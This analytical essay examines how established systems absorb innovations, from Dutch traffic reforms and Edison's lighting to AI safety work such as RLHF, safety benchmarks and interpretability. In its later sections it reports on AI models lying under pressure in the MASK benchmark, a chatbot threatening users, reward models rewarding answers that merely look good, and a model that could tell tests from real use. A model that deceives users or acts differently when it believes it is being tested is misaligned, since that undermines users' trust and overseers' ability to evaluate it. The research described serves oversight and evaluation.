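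Delegitimisation puts innovators on the defensive. Critics have called transition management undemocratic and accused it of taking the politics out of political questions. In response, *Biting the bullet* proposes a framework for making transition management legitimate within liberal democracy while protecting its "radical core". The criticism may be fair, but innovators who answer it by adopting forms that established institutions already recognise can make the innovation less distinctive.

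The brackets in "(dis)empowerment" allow for gains as well as losses. A campaign group that joins a council committee might gain a budget and lose control of its agenda. Strategic capture suggests that innovators can also choose to be absorbed. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview, de Geus says that capture by established actors is acceptable, and even necessary for transition management to make an impact, as long as people stay alert and arrange for someone to challenge them. Her co-author Bonno Pel has argued that capture can benefit innovators.

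### Resilience, route by route

The history of the word "resilience" shows how several routes to capture can combine. The ecologist C. S. Holling used it in 1973 for an ecosystem's ability to absorb disturbance and persist, and people now also apply it to motorways and airports.

Much of this happens because the existing system keeps only the parts of an idea that fit. The ecologists' idea combined persistence with flexibility and attention to feedback, meaning how people's actions come back to affect them. Persistence was useful to anyone running an airport. Flexibility came to mean only more flexible ways to provide the same service. Feedback, which might have led someone to ask whether there should be so many flights, dropped out.

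The goal then changed too. An ecologist might ask whether a forest can recover from a fire, perhaps with a different mix of trees, while an airport manager wants to know how soon the runway will reopen. The manager would naturally measure resilience by hours of closure and cancelled flights. By those measures, an airport that handles more flights every year in all weathers is very resilient. Once contingency plans and contracts include such targets, staff can work towards resilience without having heard of the ecological idea.

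Purchase explains little, because nobody owns a concept, although an operator can hire specialists in it. Funding may have played a part. Fazey and Colvin report that private-sector involvement in US adaptation to climate change has reinforced existing economic interests. But Sharpe and colleagues describe the change in the word's use without tracing how it happened, so this account of the routes is a reconstruction.

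Engineers were using "resilience" in the nineteenth century for a material's capacity to spring back after a load, long before ecologists took up the word, so a motorway engineer who talks about a resilient road may have borrowed nothing from Holling. Holling himself later distinguished "engineering resilience", the speed of return to normal, from the ecological kind. The charge of capture is therefore strongest where planners use the ecological idea, and its good reputation, to justify keeping everything as it is.

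### Capture without a plan

An existing system can capture an innovation without anyone intending it, although the word "capture" suggests intent. People can want a motorway open during a flood without trying to capture ecology. H3Uni remarks that nobody likes to consider a future that takes away their power or livelihood. This gives people a motive to prefer safe changes, but it doesn't mean they conspire to capture innovations.

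Budgets and rules can lead to capture even when no official is trying to protect the existing system. Suppose a council runs 100 pilot schemes. Half fit its existing departments and budgets, and half would require it to change them. Each year, officials renew the schemes that have run smoothly, so those that fit have an 80 percent chance of renewal and the others have a 40 percent chance. After three years, about 26 of the schemes that fit and 3 of the others will remain. The same process can change a single scheme if, at each annual review, its managers drop the features that caused trouble.

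Many universities, for example, encourage research across disciplines, but posts and promotions still depend on single-discipline departments. Young researchers soon learn, without being told, to describe joint work in terms their own department will reward.

*How to account for the dark sides of social innovation?* gives a similar explanation for the troubling side of renewable energy schemes in which consumers are also producers. The causes it identifies include path dependence, where past choices and investments limit later ones, and contradictions within the existing system.

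The best response to a capture still depends on whether anyone intended it. A company determined to neutralise a rival will look for another route if a competition authority blocks the purchase. If a budget rule caused the capture, changing the rule may be enough, and accusing the officials of bad faith would probably lose their help.

Leaving intent out of the definition makes capture easier to allege. Almost every innovation loses something as it spreads, and some of what it loses never worked. The cooperative's members, for example, may have stopped voting on prices because the meetings were dull. A critic who alleges capture should be able to identify the part that mattered and that the existing system removed, show that it worked somewhere or at least never had a fair trial, and show that people dropped it because it clashed with existing budgets, rules or interests. On resilience, Sharpe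 and colleagues identify the missing part but do not show the other two things.

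## When an absorbed innovation still changes the system

*Trojan horses in System Innovation* (Pel, 2012) offers a qualified defence of capture. Pel observes that an innovation has little chance of changing a system if nobody inside that system will adopt it. He argues that innovators who want influence therefore have to let established organisations take up their ideas, and that those ideas can then change the organisations.

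### The price of influence

Pel assumes that problems such as congestion come from the way the present system works, so small improvements will not solve them. An innovation has to disrupt the system to transform it, but it also has to spread, and the people who decide whether it spreads mostly work for that system. A company's equipment and expertise might lose their value, and professionals might feel that a new policy has made their work pointless.

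Pel calls this the "paradox of acceptable novelty". An initiative must be radical enough to transform the system but shallow enough to be accepted by it. Innovators often try to avoid the problem by developing an idea in a protected niche until it is strong enough to compete, but he thinks this only postpones it. He cites Adrian Smith's work on ecological housing and organic food, whose pioneers had to tone down their ideas in many ways to fit regulations and formal standards.

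The paradox can be treated as a practical difficulty, because its two demands flatly contradict each other only if everyone sees the innovation the same way and continues to do so. In practice, people see different things in it and change their minds. An innovation can therefore look harmless to the people who have to let it in and still contain something that later changes how they work.

Pel compares this to the Trojan horse. The Greeks could not break into Troy, so they left a wooden horse as a gift, with soldiers hidden inside. It was too big for the main entrance, so the Trojans pulled down part of their own wall to get it in. Pel adds that the Trojans could have won by accepting the horse and dealing with the soldiers, which is how he understands capture. He concludes that innovators should not treat either acceptance or rejection as final, because the meaning of an innovation keeps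 changing after people adopt it.

The argument's early steps are hard to dispute. The political scientist James Meadowcroft, whom Pel quotes, was surprised that officials had ever adopted an approach that openly called for system change, but not that they diluted it. The last step is the weak point. Although something radical can survive inside a harmless form, the argument doesn't establish how often it does.

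### Following an idea from hand to hand

Pel uses "translation", a concept from the sociology of technology, to study what happens to an innovation after people adopt it. Each person who adopts an idea emphasizes the parts that suit their purposes and plays down the rest, so the idea changes as it spreads. Suppose campaigners want to close a high street to cars on Sundays because they think streets belong to people on foot. Shopkeepers might support the closure to attract customers, and doctors to encourage exercise, while the police might agree as long as it ends by six. None of them has accepted the campaigners' principle, but the street still closes, and residents get used to walking down the middle of it.

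For his doctorate, Pel spent four years studying four attempts to change Dutch traffic management, and the paper compares two of them. For each case he drew on about 12 transcribed interviews and on reports, minutes, evaluations, trade journals and his own observations. He asked what both the initiators and the adopters had kept quiet about.

### Traffic managed as a network

The first case began in 2003, when the Luteijn commission, a group of senior people from government and business, reported on congestion on the A4 motorway around The Hague. The commission was supposed to consider the demand for travel as well as the supply of roads, but it had fewer options to propose after a plan for road pricing fell through in a heated political debate during its deliberations. It argued that nobody could understand the A4's problems without looking at commuting across the whole urban area. Many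 public bodies and transport operators each managed a piece of the area's transport network, but drivers neither knew nor cared where one authority's territory ended.

The commission arranged its measures in stages, with the easiest first, so that early successes would build trust for the harder ones. Authorities began to coordinate how they treated slippery roads, responded to accidents, and timed bridge openings and traffic lights. One experiment rewarded drivers for avoiding the rush hour. A leading advocate said the stages were leading towards a new transport authority, which would threaten the independence of the existing bodies, and that the group carefully avoided any hint of this.

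The adopters had their own uses for the plan. Traffic engineers welcomed it as a chance to manage traffic properly. Administrators and consultants cared less about the analysis than about building trust between neighbouring authorities, and businesses hoped for less bureaucracy and saw an opportunity to lobby. Local governments kept thinking about their own territory. Because somebody had to decide which roads belonged to the network and what was wrong with them, a council could use the new language to press an old claim. Conflicts returned once the plans became detailed, and elections made it hard to sustain the trust that cooperation depended on.

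The plan had a radical aim but looked modest when it was introduced, and its adopters then made it less radical. Pel still counts it as a modern Trojan horse, because thinking in networks became standard in Dutch traffic policy and led to further innovations. But he also calls the change fairly incremental, since it altered the means of fighting congestion but not the goal. On a Three Horizons map where H3 is less need to travel, better-timed traffic lights would probably be H2 minus, for the same reason as software that eases congestion.

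A joint transport authority for the Rotterdam and The Hague area started work in 2015, after Pel wrote. But it took over duties from two older regional bodies, so its existence does not show that the commission's approach led to it.

### Shared Space

Shared Space, whose slogan was "safety through chaos", started out as the more provocative idea. Its best-known advocate, the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, wanted to remove traffic signs and the barriers between different kinds of traffic so that people would have to pay attention to one another.

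The town of Haren rebuilt its centre along these lines after a series of design sessions with residents. Local officials were pleased that the main road no longer cut the centre in two. Many elderly people felt threatened, parents worried about their children, and the cyclists' association had lost the separate lanes it had fought for. The police objected that with fewer rules they had no legal basis for enforcement. Traffic institutes wanted to restrict the approach to residential areas with little traffic until there was evidence that it worked.

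The slogan attracted a lot of publicity. Shared Space gained a European project, its own institute and a place in courses on traffic, and towns in other countries tried it. But designers compromised at each site, so the resulting streets were much less daring than the slogan.

In their second official publication, the advocates shifted to presenting Shared Space mainly as a way for residents and specialists to design streets together, and toned down their attack on established ideas about traffic safety. They also began a research project with an organisation for visually impaired people, who cannot easily negotiate with drivers by eye contact and whom the first enthusiasts had overlooked.

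Pel interprets this as a Trojan horse strategy that the advocates adopted late, after confrontation had won them attention. It could also have been a retreat, depending on their main aim. The later version still involved residents in designing streets, but it gave up most of the challenge to the traffic safety rules. Some of the taming was also a correction, because blind people should be able to cross a street safely.

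The two cases are good evidence that "radical" and "tame" are not fixed properties of an innovation. They are weaker evidence that absorption leads to transformation, because neither case had clearly led to it by 2012. Pel also chose them from his four cases as contrasting examples. In the A4 case, his evidence of a hidden aim comes partly from someone who claimed to have hidden it, and people who have compromised have a reason to remember the compromise as a deliberate tactic.

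### Edison's light in the forms of gas

Pel's most successful example dates from 1878, when Thomas Edison announced a plan to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan with electric light. According to the Thomas Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System*, he intended to distribute electricity through underground mains like those for gas, run the wires through buildings in existing gas pipes, put the lamps in converted gas fittings and charge by meter. Gas customers could turn each light on and off separately, which was one reason to wire electric lamps in parallel, so that switching one off left the others on.

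Imitating gas had drawbacks. AcaWiki's *When innovations meet institutions*, a summary of a 2001 paper by Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas, notes that the meters were enormously expensive. *How innovators negotiate entrenched mental models. Lessons from Thomas Edison* (Silberzahn, 2023) reports that a gas flame gave about as much light as a 12-watt bulb and that Edison deliberately kept his lamps similarly dim.

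Hargadon and Douglas call this approach "robust design". Its details let people place a new product in their familiar world straight away, without restricting how they might come to understand and use it later. The innovator presents some features as familiar and others as new, and hides the rest. For an innovator worried about capture, the freedom to develop later matters most. The wires and meter that served a lamp could also serve a fan or an electric motor, so a household that signed up for a substitute for gas could end up with something quite different.

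Hargadon and Douglas contrast the electric light with Edison's phonograph and with Prodigy, an early online service, both of which they consider too radical for users to make sense of. The comparison helps show that a familiar form matters, but it doesn't show how often innovations outgrow that form. Finding that out would require cases of innovations that borrowed a familiar form and stayed within it, which are easy to miss because few people write histories of them.

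Edison's light is also an odd example of capture, because the gas companies never took it over. He copied their methods to compete with them. Commonplace's *Fiat Lux, or Who Invited Thomas Edison to the Tea Party?* recounts that New York's mayor at first refused him an operating licence, a decision often attributed to the interests of the gas industry and the lamplighters. The case therefore supports Pel's claim that looking harmless can help a disruptive innovation spread, but not his claim that an innovation can change an incumbent from the inside.

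In 1892 Edison's company merged with a rival to form General Electric, which became an incumbent itself. According to Commonplace, General Electric went on to control nearly 70 percent of the national industry and saw little need to improve the light bulb. Edison had also copied the gas companies by generating power centrally, and people who want local generation are still trying to undo that.

### How often accommodation leads further

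In *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024) compared old scenarios with later events to look for a pattern across many cases. They collected more than 100 scenario sets from web searches, five journals, archives, teaching materials and one author's own projects. Each set is a group of short accounts of how a subject, such as higher education in California, might develop by a certain year.

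They matched each scenario to one of four types. In a baseline scenario, the present system carries on. In a collapse, it becomes stuck in dysfunction, which could mean a recession rather than ruin. A New Equilibrium results from accommodation, in which the existing system accepts a change to keep its main structure, as when governments bailed out banks in 2008. In a transformation, a new system with new rules replaces the old one.

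The team dropped any set with a poor match, which left 78, and then judged which path each subject had followed. For example, they decided that office and professional work had moved between 2007 and 2020 from a baseline of "Virtual Teams Collaborating", through an accommodation called "Socially-Centric Work", to a transformation called "Personalized Professions". Only 25 of the 78 sets had reached the end of the period they covered.

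| Where the subject had got to | All 78 sets | The 25 sets whose time had run out |
|---|---|---|
| **Still in the baseline** | 26 | 3 |
| **Collapse** | 22 | 7 |
| **Accommodation** | 21 | 9 |
| **Between collapse and accommodation** | 2 | 1 |
| **Transformation, through accommodation** | 5 | 4 |
| **Transformation, through a mixture of the two** | 1 | 0 |
| **Transformation, straight from the baseline** | 1 | 1 |

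Seven subjects reached transformation, five of them through accommodation and none through collapse alone. On his blog, Hines admits that he and the team had expected collapse to be the main route, because they thought people find the will for real change only in a crisis. The result went against their expectations, which counts in the study's favour.

Among the 25 completed sets, 13 subjects entered accommodation and 4 of those went on to transformation. That makes 4 in 13 a possible but shaky starting rate for judging new cases.

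There are too few cases to tell which route is better. Twenty of the completed subjects clearly went through either accommodation or collapse. Four of them reached transformation, all through accommodation. If the route made no difference, all four would still fall among the 13 accommodations about 15 percent of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). The periods were also short, at 10 to 16 years. Hines and colleagues point out that France did not have a stable democracy until about eighty years after its revolution, so some of the subjects they left in accommodation or collapse may still transform.

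The results also depend on the analysts' judgement, as Hines and colleagues acknowledge. They say they found no clear guidance on how to tell when a system has moved from one horizon to the next, and they give no figure for how often two analysts would have agreed. The chemical industry appears twice in their list, in a scenario set made for Dow Chemical covering 2004 to 2020 and in another covering 2011 to 2021. They judged that the industry had reached transformation in the first and only accommodation in the second. The different starting points may explain this, but Dow's transformation scenario included breakthroughs that would reduce the industry's dependence on hydrocarbons, and in 2020 the industry still made most of its products from oil and gas.

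The Dow set came from one author's projects. His projects supplied about a quarter of the 78 sets but four of the seven transformations, including three of the four that went through accommodation in the completed sets. He may have known his subjects better than his colleagues knew theirs, or he may have been more willing to judge that his own scenarios had come true.

The biggest problem for the question of capture is that the study's New Equilibrium category does not separate captured innovations from smooth transitions. Hines and colleagues write that it resembles both the smooth transition and the capture and extension described by H3Uni. The four subjects that passed through accommodation might therefore have been smooth transitions, while the nine that stayed there might have been captured. As a result, the study does not show how often a captured innovation goes on to transform anything.

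South Africa between 1992 and 2002, one of the four, shows that the category can hide how differently people would judge the same outcome. The governing National Party negotiated an end to apartheid, and the 1994 election led to a power-sharing government. This compromise opened the way to the third horizon for someone who wanted majority rule, but it preserved much of the old order for someone who wanted land and wealth to change hands.

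### A story that fits every compromise

Anyone who has given in to an established organisation can claim to be waiting to change it from inside. A campaigner who accepts a seat on a powerless committee can say that the real work will come later, and so can a company that has dropped every awkward feature of its product. Nobody can prove them wrong until the outcome is clear, and even then they can say they need more time.

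In a footnote, Pel mentions the Trojan Rabbit in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. The French take it into their castle, but the knights have forgotten to hide inside. Pel uses the joke to illustrate a case where the power to transform is absent rather than hidden, but he offers no way to tell the two cases apart from outside.

A Trojan horse can also serve the incumbents. Pel mentions carbon capture and storage as an apparent Trojan horse. It appears to help climate policy, but critics fear that it will lead to decades more fossil fuel use.

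*How to account for the dark sides of social innovation?*, which Pel wrote with four colleagues in 2023, describes a related excuse. Supporters of an innovation sometimes call its faults "growing pains", which lets them dismiss any criticism as premature. But the article also says that capture is often temporary, and that innovations with apparent faults may turn out in hindsight to have been stepping stones. Both points can be true, but someone deciding today whether to accept a compromise doesn't have that hindsight.

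The article also warns against the opposite mistake of criticizing too sweepingly, which can deprive a useful scheme of political support and discourage people from joining it. Some advocates of a universal basic income, for instance, have ridiculed small experiments for falling so far short of the full policy. If critics treat every compromise as a defeat, they may stop experiments that could have led to larger changes.

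Secrecy also causes problems. If the A4 reformers wanted a new transport authority, councillors who agreed to coordinate traffic lights had no chance to debate it. A hidden aim is also easy to lose. As founders leave and new staff learn the official purpose, there may be nobody left after a few years who remembers the original aim. Pel accepts that the outcome depends on sustained effort to keep the innovation acceptable and the hidden aim alive. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview, de Geus warns that the outside challenge she recommends is easily pushed off the agenda.

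The A4 reformers could at least name the change they had hidden, so an outsider who learned of the plan could check whether an authority had appeared and whether their stages had led to it. Someone who cannot name the hidden change, or explain how it would take effect, has given no reason to expect anything other than ordinary capture.

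## AI safety research that became part of commercial products

Paul Christiano works on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. At OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. His larger aim was to build on RLHF to supervise systems whose work people could no longer check unaided. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, so the method's history is a good test of what happens to safety research once companies adopt it.

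### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind addressed the problem that many goals are hard to express as a number. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly, and a crude one might reward it for pushing the dirt onto the floor. The researchers linked this problem to a wider worry about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values.

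Their method replaces the formula with comparisons. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour. The original program then practises getting high scores, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions much as chess ratings do. If it gives two clips total scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

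The method needed little human labour. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But the reward model only approximates a person's judgement, so a program can learn to earn high scores for behaviour the person doesn't want. Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by collecting new comparisons throughout training.

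### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, most of which came from people using OpenAI's models, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

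The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them is much cheaper to run, so the result mattered commercially as well as for safety.

The direct evidence on safety was more mixed. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues also state that it learned mostly the preferences of the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, not "human values" in general.

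OpenAI used the same approach, with conversations added to the training data, for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

RLHF was once the whole post-training recipe but has since become one part of it. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how developers in 2024 added rewards based on results a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its R1 model in January 2025. Several developers now train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then train one general model to match them all.

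Human preferences still matter for requests with no single right answer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model in July, lists "preference selection" among the jobs Anthropic pays workers to do. Anthropic also trains the model towards a written statement of values, which it calls a constitution. But reinforcement learning is now used for much more than making models agreeable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes RLHF as the precursor of the training behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

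### Did RLHF speed up AI more than it made it safer?

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder safety problems until they have built the basic solutions and seen how these fail. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide who is right, and the judge's decisions become the training signal. He added that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change when they caught up.

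His defence is that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that in the meantime they could have built nearly the same product by training models to imitate good conversations. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He thought nobody else had been about to do the same thing. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

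Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of the total, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. All of these figures are guesses, and they leave out Habryka's main worry apart from speed, which was the entry of more companies into the race, including large ones that would be harder to regulate.

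Several pieces of evidence bear on whether imitation would have done nearly as well:

- **InstructGPT's own tests.** Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time to a version of GPT-3 that had only learned from written examples. This counts against Christiano, though a preference in a test is not the same as a sale.
- **Two later OpenAI models.** OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without a reward model and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things too, and the earlier model had already learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly.
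- **Microsoft's Bing chatbot.** In February 2023 it insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took this as a sign of what companies get without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The first of these is the best evidence, and it suggests that RLHF did make a noticeably better product. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, but nobody has established how much of that popularity came from RLHF and how much from its other attractions, such as being free and easy to use.

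It is harder to tell whether others would soon have done the same. Christiano and colleagues cited research on learning from human ratings going back to 2011, so the idea was not theirs alone. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF, in September 2022, before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had earlier led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Nearly every developer now uses some descendant of the method. This shows that the method is useful, but it doesn't show when developers would have found it without OpenAI's example.

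Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology. Christiano replied that making something happen sooner is a real effect. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the value of the work depends on what safety researchers did with the head start. Christiano conceded that most of the methods he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models as weak as GPT-3 and only began to work later, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime.

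### RLHF on different maps

RLHF helped the present system grow by turning a model that was awkward to use into one that people would pay for. The two sides disagree only about how much sooner this happened because of RLHF.

Whether RLHF also brought a different system nearer depends on which third horizon one wants, as with the electric car. For someone who wants companies to prove their systems safe before release, RLHF both supported the existing system and brought the desired one nearer. It gave researchers a working method to improve and realistic failures to study. It did not provide the proof, because a reward model learns what people approve of, and Christiano accepts that some answers look fine but are bad. For someone who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, RLHF is H2 minus. It used up time before any agreement existed, and better-behaved chatbots may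 have made an agreement seem less urgent.

People who want democratic control of AI could reasonably see RLHF as either helping or hindering that goal. RLHF created a definite point at which somebody's preferences enter the system. OpenAI used the judgements of its contractors and researchers, but the mathematics would work just as well with those of a representative sample of the public.

It is less clear that OpenAI captured RLHF. Employees of OpenAI and DeepMind developed it, and they wanted companies to use it. A critic could still object that RLHF began as a first step and that the companies treated it as the solution. That criticism applies more to how the companies talked about safety than to the research, which continued.

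### When a more capable model counts as a safer one

When a company reports that people prefer its new model, the model may be safer, more capable or both. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tried to separate the two. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, follow general ability.

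They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are in the same order, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means they are in reverse order.

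| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
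| **Human-written jailbreaks** | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| **Sycophancy** | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| **WMDP, biosecurity** | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main US college entrance exams, which are supposed to test the same thing, correlate at 81.5 percent. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

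Ordinary improvements to AI can be labelled safety research without any intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues describe work that counts as safety research because a safety team did it. They also describe researchers who present ordinary improvements as safety work to win grants, and companies that do so for good publicity. Warnings from a benchmark's makers had little effect, they found. BBQ, a test of bias, contains a set of questions whose answers are clear from the text. Its makers included these for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

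A safety improvement that correlates highly with general capability can still be real. For example, a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more will harm fewer patients. But a problem that shrinks as models improve will probably shrink without safety researchers, so Ren and colleagues want them to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse. They also point out that more capable models are more useful to someone building a weapon, so a model's overall risk can rise while many of its safety scores improve.

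The study compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular technique works. InstructGPT started from the same kind of model as GPT-3 but gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often, so the gain did not come from model size. The figure of "around half" also depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that most people would call a capability test, because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise AI.

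### Later attempts to separate safety from capability

Ren also led the most direct follow-up, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first asked a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it treated as true, then put it in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They counted a lie only when the second answer contradicted the first. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87 percent with accuracy and minus 60 percent with honesty, so models trained with more of it tended to be more accurate but, if anything, less honest under pressure.

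In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the models on the main score.

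Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a reason to be careful with all such figures. The 2024 study used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but they came from one period, and the correlations may not hold for today's models. The general finding has held up better than the individual numbers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduces some weaknesses more than scale alone would.

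*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) questions whether testing only the model can show whether it is safe. The knowledge that lets a chatbot tutor a chemistry student can also help someone do harm, so safety depends on who uses the system and for what.

Benchmarks that mostly measure capability help the present system by making its ordinary growth look like progress on safety. Benchmarks that separate safety from capability could help bring about a system in which companies have to prove safety or a public regulator checks it. MASK is one candidate for the second kind. It came partly out of criticism of the industry, and Anthropic now includes it in its release process, in the assessment of Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can run it too, because 1,000 of its examples have been published. But a company that tests its own model can still decide what result is good enough.

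### Interpretability for sale

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model instead of judging it only by its answers. Safety researchers value this work because a model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. It is also becoming a business. Goodfire, a US start-up, sells what its *Our Series B* calls a "model design environment", which customers use to understand and improve their models and monitor them in use. In February 2026 the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the company's earlier investors.

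Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, openly criticizes the industry he sells to. "I think what we're doing right now is quite reckless," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*. He may be right that better tools are the remedy, but they probably also help the present system grow, because a company that can find and fix faults in its models can sell those models to more cautious customers. The funding shows that investors expect a market for the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools have made any model safer.

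Anthropic's own release assessments offer a stronger case for interpretability as H2 plus. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal workings of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. This weakens any proof of safety based on behaviour alone, and researchers could learn it only by examining the model's internals. People who want proof before release should therefore see interpretability as one of the most promising innovations, while those who want public control would want to know who gets to examine the models. In this case Anthropic examined its own model, found that its awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behaviour, and released it.

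Whether a safety technique helps the present system grow or mainly reduces harm can depend on what the company would have done without it. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted use. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are programs that detect risky requests. Its test scores are close to those of Mythos 5 except where the classifiers intervene, and there they fall to about those of an older model. If Anthropic would have kept the model from the general public without the classifiers, they helped the present system grow by making a wider sale possible. If it would have sold the model anyway, they mainly reduced the harm.

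## AI companies' promises to limit themselves

Companies have their own reasons to do safety research, since it often helps them sell their products. Some AI companies have also made promises that would cost them money to keep. They have put a nonprofit in charge of the business, promised to stop training models that became too dangerous, and let outsiders work in their offices and publish what they find. Someone who wants developers to prove their systems safe before release could see these promises as the beginnings of that future. Whether they lead to it depends largely on who can enforce them once they become expensive.

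### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. In its April 2018 charter, it wrote that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that project instead. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

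Computing power was expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a company under its control that could take investors' money. The company capped their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to those investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. Outside the company, the main people who could intervene were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities.

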